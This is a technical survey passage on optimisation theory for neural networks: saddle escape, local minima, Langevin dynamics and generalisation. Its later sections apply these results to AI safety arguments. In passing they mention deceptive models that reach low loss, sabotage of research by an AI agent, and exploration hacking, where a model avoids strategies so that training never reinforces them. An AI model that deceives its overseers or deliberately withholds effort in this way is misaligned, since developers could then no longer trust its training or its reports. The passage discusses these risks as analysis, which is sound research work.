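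Other results cover very wide networks on a fixed training set. Safran and Shamir cite several proofs that a network has no spurious minima if it is large enough compared with the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that GD from a random start succeeds on sufficiently overparameterised networks, under suitable assumptions. But they note that some width bounds exclude spurious valleys but not flat spurious minima. None of these results shows that ordinary deep networks have both properties that make PGD's guarantee global.

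### Degenerate saddles

Extra neurons can also create stationary points with zero curvature in some directions. In *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, Anandkumar and Ge (2016) name two causes already described, vanishing neurons and identical neurons. They ask whether higher derivatives can distinguish such points from minima.

They call x a p-th order local minimum if, close to x, the loss at y is never lower than f(x) − C‖y − x‖^{p+1} for some constant C. For p = 3, a point qualifies exactly when three conditions hold:

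- the gradient is zero;
- no Hessian eigenvalue is negative;
- the third derivative is zero along every direction in which the curvature is zero.

The third condition excludes zero for x³, and it also excludes the origin in the three-weight network, where the loss falls as t³.

Anandkumar and Ge's algorithm finds a point that approximately satisfies these conditions in polynomial time. It alternates between two steps:

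1. Take a step of Nesterov and Polyak's method.
2. Look for a group of Hessian eigenvectors with small eigenvalues along which the third derivative is large. If there is one, draw random directions within it until the third derivative along one of them is large enough, then move in whichever sense lowers the loss.

Step 2 must allow small positive eigenvalues, because all the eigenvalues can be positive at points arbitrarily close to a degenerate saddle. As a result, the algorithm sometimes leaves a true local minimum. For example, on x² − 100x³ + x⁴, it can leave the minimum at zero and find the global minimum near 75.

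The method is impractical for large networks. The third derivative has d³ entries, or 10¹⁸ for a million parameters, and the guaranteed decrease in the loss shrinks as d⁻⁶. The method also fails to exclude the corresponding saddle in a network with four weights. At a distance t from the origin, the loss ½(w₁w₂w₃w₄ − 1)² falls by at most order t⁴, so the origin is a third-order local minimum.

Finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard, even for functions with bounded derivatives and a global minimum in the unit ball. The proof adds ‖x‖⁶ to a polynomial p whose terms all have degree four. If p is never negative, the origin is the only fourth-order local minimum of the sum. If p is negative somewhere, the sum is negative at every fourth-order local minimum. Finding one therefore determines whether p is ever negative, the same NP-hard question that arises in testing for a local minimum.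 Higher orders are at least as hard, because every local minimum of a higher order is also one of order four.

Some networks can be much easier to train than this worst case. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Tinaz and others that, when ReLU networks learn a linear function, GD from a moderately small random start converges quickly to a global minimum despite non-strict saddles.

### Leaving a poor local minimum

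A tiny push is enough to escape a strict saddle because the slope then carries GD further away. At a local minimum, GD undoes the push, so the iterate can escape only if the noise repeatedly moves it uphill until it crosses a barrier.

Langevin dynamics is the standard model of this process. In continuous time it follows

dx = −∇f(x)dt + √(2/β)dW,

where W is Brownian motion and 1/β is the temperature. If the lowest way out of a minimum rises by h, the average wait at low temperatures is proportional to e^{βh}, according to a classical formula due to Eyring and Kramers.

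In the running example, the barrier between the two minima is h = 1/4, and the formula gives an average wait of about 4.4e^{β/4} units of time to cross it. This is about 660 at a temperature of 0.05 and 98,000 at 0.025. PGD's temperature, ηr²/(2d), is far lower, at about 0.00001 with η = 1/2 and noise of typical length 0.01. At that temperature, leaving the saddle takes about 5 units of time, while crossing from one minimum to the other takes about 10⁸⁶⁸⁶.

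Raising the temperature shortens the wait but keeps the iterate further from the minimum. Each direction of upward curvature adds about half the temperature to the average loss, so d directions add about d/(2β). To keep this excess below a fixed c, β must be at least d/(2c), so the wait grows as e^{hd/(2c)}, exponentially in the dimension. With h = 0.25 and c = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰ for d = 10.

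SGD noise only partly resembles this model. Corlouer and colleagues found that SGD in deep linear networks has approximately the same long-run distribution as Langevin dynamics, but only when the labels contain errors.

Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View: When Does SGD Escape Local Minima?*, argue that SGD can avoid some local minima without waiting to cross a barrier. Let y_t = x_t − η∇f(x_t) be the point that SGD would reach without noise, and let ξ_t be the noise in the gradient. Then

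y_{t+1} = y_t − ηξ_t − η∇f(y_t − ηξ_t).

The noise averages to zero, so on average y follows the mean gradient over a neighbourhood whose size is set by ηξ. SGD on f therefore behaves, on average, like GD on a smoothed version of f. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if this smoothed function always slopes down towards some solution x*, SGD gets close to x* and stays near it with at least a constant probability.

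Smoothing removes minima that are narrow compared with the noise. Take

f(x) = x²/2 + (1 − cos 20x)/20,

which has seven local minima. GD with small steps from x = 1 stops at about 0.89. If ηξ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.15, smoothing shrinks the waves by a factor of about 90, and zero becomes the only minimum. SGD then drifts towards zero, although with η = 0.1 it keeps fluctuating by about 0.35 until the user reduces the step size.

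This result doesn't contradict the exponential waiting times, which arise when a basin is too wide and deep for the noise to smooth away. Kleinberg and colleagues found experimentally that neural network losses often satisfy their slope condition locally. But the spurious minima that Huang and colleagues analysed attract SGD itself, so sampling noise does not remove them in that setting.

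## What the guarantee says about the reliability of a trained model

The PGD theorem guarantees that training reaches at least one point where the training loss has a small slope and no strongly negative curvature. If the loss has no spurious minima or degenerate saddles, and ε is small enough, that point has nearly the lowest possible training loss. But people who use a model care how it behaves on new inputs, and sometimes also what it was like earlier in training, and conclusions about either need further assumptions.

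### From the training loss to the expected loss

The training loss f is an average over the examples someone has collected. The expected loss F is the average over the whole distribution those examples came from, and it is usually smoother. Suppose F(x) = x²/2 and

f(x) = x²/2 + 0.001 cos(1000x).

F and f never differ by more than 0.001, but f has more than 300 local minima between −1 and 1. One is near 0.9, where F is about 0.4 above its minimum value. Gradient descent with small enough steps can stop at any of these minima.

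Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, give a method that avoids such minima. They assume that F is bounded and has a Lipschitz gradient and Hessian, and that |f(x) − F(x)| ≤ ν for every x. The training loss f need not even be differentiable, because the method uses only its values:

1. Draw m random vectors z whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance s².
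2. Compute z(f(x + z) − f(x))/s² for each one, and let g be the average.
3. Move to x − η(g + ξ), where η = 1/ℓ and ξ is a small random vector, as in PGD.

On average, g is the gradient of a smoothed version of f. In the example, smoothing with s = 0.01 shrinks the ripple by a factor of e⁵⁰ and leaves the bowl almost unchanged.

If ν is at most a constant times √(ε³/ρ)/d, the method finds an ε-second-order stationary point of F, with high probability, in a polynomial number of evaluations of f. A short calculation gives the same limit. The method uses s = √(ε/(ρd)), so a typical z has length √(ε/ρ). Smoothing F over that distance changes its curvature by at most about √(ρε), which is within the tolerance for an ε-second-order stationary point. Smoothing the error f − F can add up to ν/s² = νρd/ε to the curvature, which stays below √(ρε) only if ν is at most √(ε³/ρ)/d.

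Jin and colleagues also proved that no method with polynomially many evaluations can tolerate a larger error, apart from logarithmic factors. With exponentially many evaluations, the limit rises to order √(ε³/ρ), and no method works beyond that. A likely reason for this second limit is that the decrease guaranteed by the cubic Taylor bound near a saddle with curvature −√(ρε) is also of order √(ε³/ρ), so an error of that size can hide it completely.

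The tolerance is small in high dimensions. For ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 10⁶ parameters, it is about 10⁻⁹, ignoring constants. The best earlier result allowed an error of order ε²/d⁸, or 10⁻⁵². Sampling error at a single point typically falls as 1/√n with n examples. If individual losses vary by about 1, reducing this error to 10⁻⁹ takes about 10¹⁸ examples, and doing so at every point at once takes more.

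Jin and colleagues cite work by Mei and others showing that, if each example's loss is smooth and some further conditions hold, the gradient and Hessian of the training loss f approach those of the population loss F everywhere as the dataset grows. An approximate local minimum of f is then also one of F, with slightly larger tolerances.

Large networks can violate the assumption that f and F are close. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that they can reach zero training error even when the labels are random. In that case f is zero, but the network's predictions on new examples are no better than guesses. A two-layer network with 2n + k parameters can fit any labels for n examples with k inputs each. For 50,000 small colour images with 3,072 pixel values each, that is about 103,000 parameters.

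### Which minimum training finds

Networks trained on real labels usually predict well on new data from the same source, so the choice among the many parameter settings that fit the training data must matter. Levine presents Watanabe's singular learning theory as a precise account of this choice for Bayesian learning, which averages over all parameter settings, weighting each by how plausible it is and how well it fits the data.

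The volume of parameters whose expected loss is within t of the minimum shrinks roughly as t^c as t approaches 0, where c is called the learning coefficient. At an isolated minimum that curves upward in all d directions, c = d/2. For the loss a²b², every point on either axis is a minimum, so low-loss parameters take up more volume and c is ½ instead of 1. The two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)² also has c = ½, because its minima form curves.

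If the model can represent the true distribution exactly and some regularity conditions hold, the Bayesian prediction error on new data averages about c/n. With more data, Bayesian learning also puts more of its weight near the minima with the smallest c. Whether gradient descent favours the same minima is an open question, and the PGD theorem doesn't distinguish between minima.

One of Levine's open problems concerns the saddles that deep linear networks pass during training. The local version of c makes sense at a minimum but not at a saddle, where nearby points with lower loss fill a volume that doesn't shrink with u. One candidate replacement counts only points whose loss is within u of the saddle's, above or below. Levine asks for the right definition, its value at each saddle, and a proof that it does or doesn't rise from one saddle to the next as the loss falls.

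The candidate distinguishes simple saddles from minima but not from one another. For a quadratic saddle in d ≥ 3 dimensions with no zero eigenvalues, the exponent is always 1, however many directions lead downward, whereas at minima it is d/2. The saddles of deep linear networks have directions of zero curvature, which can change the exponent.

### Equal loss and different behaviour

The discussion so far concerns new data from the same distribution as the training data. On other inputs, two models with equal training loss can behave very differently. For example, suppose a model computes w₁a + w₂b, where the inputs a and b are each 1 or −1. In training, a and b are always equal, and the label is their common value. The loss is then ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is a global minimum.

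If a deployed model receives a = 1 and b = −1, it outputs w₁ − w₂, which can be any number. GD from zero weights reaches w₁ = w₂ = ½, so the output is 0. If the input b is multiplied by 3 before training, GD from zero reaches the weights 0.1 and 0.3, and the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the same sign as b. Multiplying a by 3 instead gives 0.8, which has the same sign as a. The training loss is zero in all three cases, and a test on held-out data where a = b would not distinguish the three models.

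Langosco and colleagues found this kind of failure in an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. Levine calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

Levine poses an open problem based on the game. A small network learns to imitate optimal play in one dimension, with the coin placed at random in a small fraction of episodes. Levine asks for the probability, over random starting weights, that the network moves right when the coin is on the left. For linear policies, the answer depends on how the inputs are encoded and not on the starting weights, much as in the example above. For networks of finite width, the problem is open even with two hidden neurons and a coin that never moves.

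A better optimiser would not prevent any of these failures, because the training loss is already at its minimum.

### Whether gradient descent pursues its own objective

Another argument about alignment is that the problem lies in gradient descent (GD) itself. The designer wants a low loss, but GD stops wherever the gradient is zero, even at a saddle. On this view, GD minimises the size of the gradient rather than the loss, so its alignment with the designer depends on how much the loss falls as the gradient shrinks.

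The first part is correct, but the conclusion is not. If GD starts at (0, 0.1) in the running example and takes small steps, the gradient's length grows from 0.099 to 0.385 before it falls towards zero at the minimum. An optimiser that minimised this length would have gone back to the saddle. One objection is that GD's behaviour is better described by stable equilibria, which are points it returns to after a small push. A strict saddle is not a stable equilibrium.

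Measuring alignment as the fall in the loss divided by the fall in the gradient's size also has a problem. Any rescaling of the gradient's size would serve equally well as GD's supposed objective, but it would change the ratio.

Another objection is that random jumps that start large and shrink over time can already bring a process close to the global minimum of any objective eventually. This is of limited use in practice because Langevin dynamics can take exponentially long to get there.

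The argument still applies to poor local minima, which are also stable. The PGD theorem rules out only strict saddles as likely stopping points for training.

### Unsafe regions on the way to the minimum

Even if training ends at a safe model, it may pass through unsafe ones, for example models that write code with a hidden backdoor. This matters if someone stops training early. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*, bounds the probability that the parameters are in a given unsafe region A at time t. The model of training is the Langevin process from the previous section, with noise of strength σ and therefore temperature σ²/2. The main assumptions are:

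- All eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between m and ℓ everywhere, with m > 0. The loss is then strongly convex, with a single minimum and no saddles.
- The noise is equally strong in every direction, and time is continuous.
- Every point in A has a loss at least h above the minimum, for some h > 0.

Let p be the long-run probability of being in A. The main bound is

P(x_t is in A) ≤ p + √(χp) · e^{−mt},

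where χ measures how far the starting distribution is from the long-run one. To compute χ, take the ratio of the two densities, subtract 1, square the result and average it over the long-run distribution. The proof shows that the square root of this quantity shrinks at least as fast as e^{−mt}. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much of the remaining difference can fall inside A. After a time of ln(χ/p)/(2m), the bound is at most 2p.

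Before that time, the probability can be far above p. Oberman illustrates this with the loss x²/2, σ² = 2 and a start at x = 10. The long-run distribution is a standard Gaussian, so p is about 0.00003 for the region from 4 to 6. But that region lies between the start and the minimum, and after 0.69 units of time the process has about a 75 per cent probability of being inside it.

The bound can also be slow to take effect. If the starting distribution is instead a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on 10, χ is about e¹⁰⁰, and the bound falls to 2p only after 55 units of time, although the true probability reaches 2p after about 4. A second result helps from the start if the starting density is nowhere more than M times the long-run density, because the probability then never exceeds Mp.

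The long-run probability p depends on h and on the strength of the noise. With m = ℓ = 1, a million parameters and σ² = 10⁻⁶, Oberman's bound for weak noise gives p ≤ e^{−500,000} for h = 1. For h = 0.25 it gives only p ≤ 1, because the noise typically keeps the loss about 0.25 above its minimum. The bound is therefore useful only if the unsafe region has a clearly higher loss than the models that training normally reaches.

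Oberman also proves a bound on p that can fall exponentially as the number of parameters grows, if the geometry of A stays fixed. The bound requires σ² to exceed ℓ/π. On a quadratic loss with ℓ = 1 and a million parameters, noise that strong keeps the average loss at least 80,000 above the minimum, so the bound is of little use for a well-trained model.

Part of the analysis carries over to nonconvex losses. The main bound uses strong convexity only to guarantee that the process approaches its long-run distribution at rate m, so the same argument works for any loss with a guaranteed rate. For example, if f is the sum of a strongly convex function and a bounded one whose highest and lowest values differ by a, the rate is at least m·e^{−2a/σ²}. With a = 0.25 and a temperature of 0.05, this lower bound is about 150 times smaller than m. At PGD's temperature of 0.00001 in the earlier example,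 it is smaller by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁸⁵⁷, so the main bound would become useful only after an impractically long time.

A saddle-escape theorem can't fill this gap. The long-run distribution requires the process to visit different minima in the right proportions, whereas PGD only has to reach one of them. If PGD starts at the saddle of the running example, it ends near (0, −1) half the time, so it could easily end in an unsafe region around that point.

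The third assumption excludes such a region, because its loss is as low as anywhere else. Oberman acknowledges that this argument therefore does not cover a deceptive model that achieves a low loss, and that detecting one requires a separate safeguard.

### Safety arguments that assume convergence

A safety argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) motivated Oberman's analysis. They propose an AI system that estimates the probabilities of statements and has no goals of its own. The system's training objective must have a unique global minimum at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and the training data. In arguing that the system is accurate, they assume that training converges to this posterior on nearly all the questions users will ask.

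A saddle-escape theorem could establish part of that assumption, because PGD does not stall at strict saddles if the objective is smooth enough. But the objective has its unique minimum as a function of the system's answers, while training changes the system's parameters. For example, the squared error of the three-weight network has a unique minimum as a function of the output, but PGD can still stop at the degenerate saddle where all the weights are zero.

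Bengio and colleagues' separate safety bound does not assume convergence. They group possible predictors by their loss and let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. If training raises that share by at most a factor C, the probability of a dangerous predictor at any step is at most CR. For R = 10⁻⁹ and C = 1,000, the bound is one in a million.

The argument that C should be small is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Escaping saddles faster would not strengthen this bound, because the bound depends on which predictors, among those with similar losses, training tends to produce.

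Convergence matters more in Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its company's research. In training, two AI systems debate a question and receive rewards according to a judge's verdict. The first of the argument's four main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with a different policy. It rests on three narrower claims:

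- Models with realistic computing power can play such an equilibrium.
- Training has converged to a local equilibrium.
- That local equilibrium is approximately a global one.

A saddle-escape theorem is relevant to the second claim. Buhl and colleagues would support that claim by observing that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable. But a plateau near a saddle can look the same, as in the earlier run of GD on the running example. A guarantee of quick escape from saddles would make a long plateau better evidence of convergence.

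The existing theorems don't cover two debaters who learn at the same time, because the debaters don't both lower the same loss. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium can be a strict saddle. For example, if one player chooses x to minimise x²/2 − y²/2 and the other chooses y to maximise it, the equilibrium is the origin, which PGD would leave.

The theorems could apply when only one debater is learning, as in a test Buhl and colleagues suggest, where one debater trains further against an opponent whose policy stays fixed. If the loss is smooth enough, PSGD would visit a policy that approximately meets the second-order conditions for a best response.

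The third claim would still need other evidence. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against SGD stopping at a local minimum. They worry more about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces that strategy.

A second-order guarantee doesn't exclude this. Suppose a debater uses a winning argument with probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}) and a losing one otherwise, with loss −p. At p = 0.001, the slope and the curvature are both about −0.001. The Hessian constant is ρ = 1/8, so for ε = 0.01 the definition allows a curvature as low as −0.035. The debater loses 999 debates out of 1,000, but its policy still counts as an approximate local minimum.
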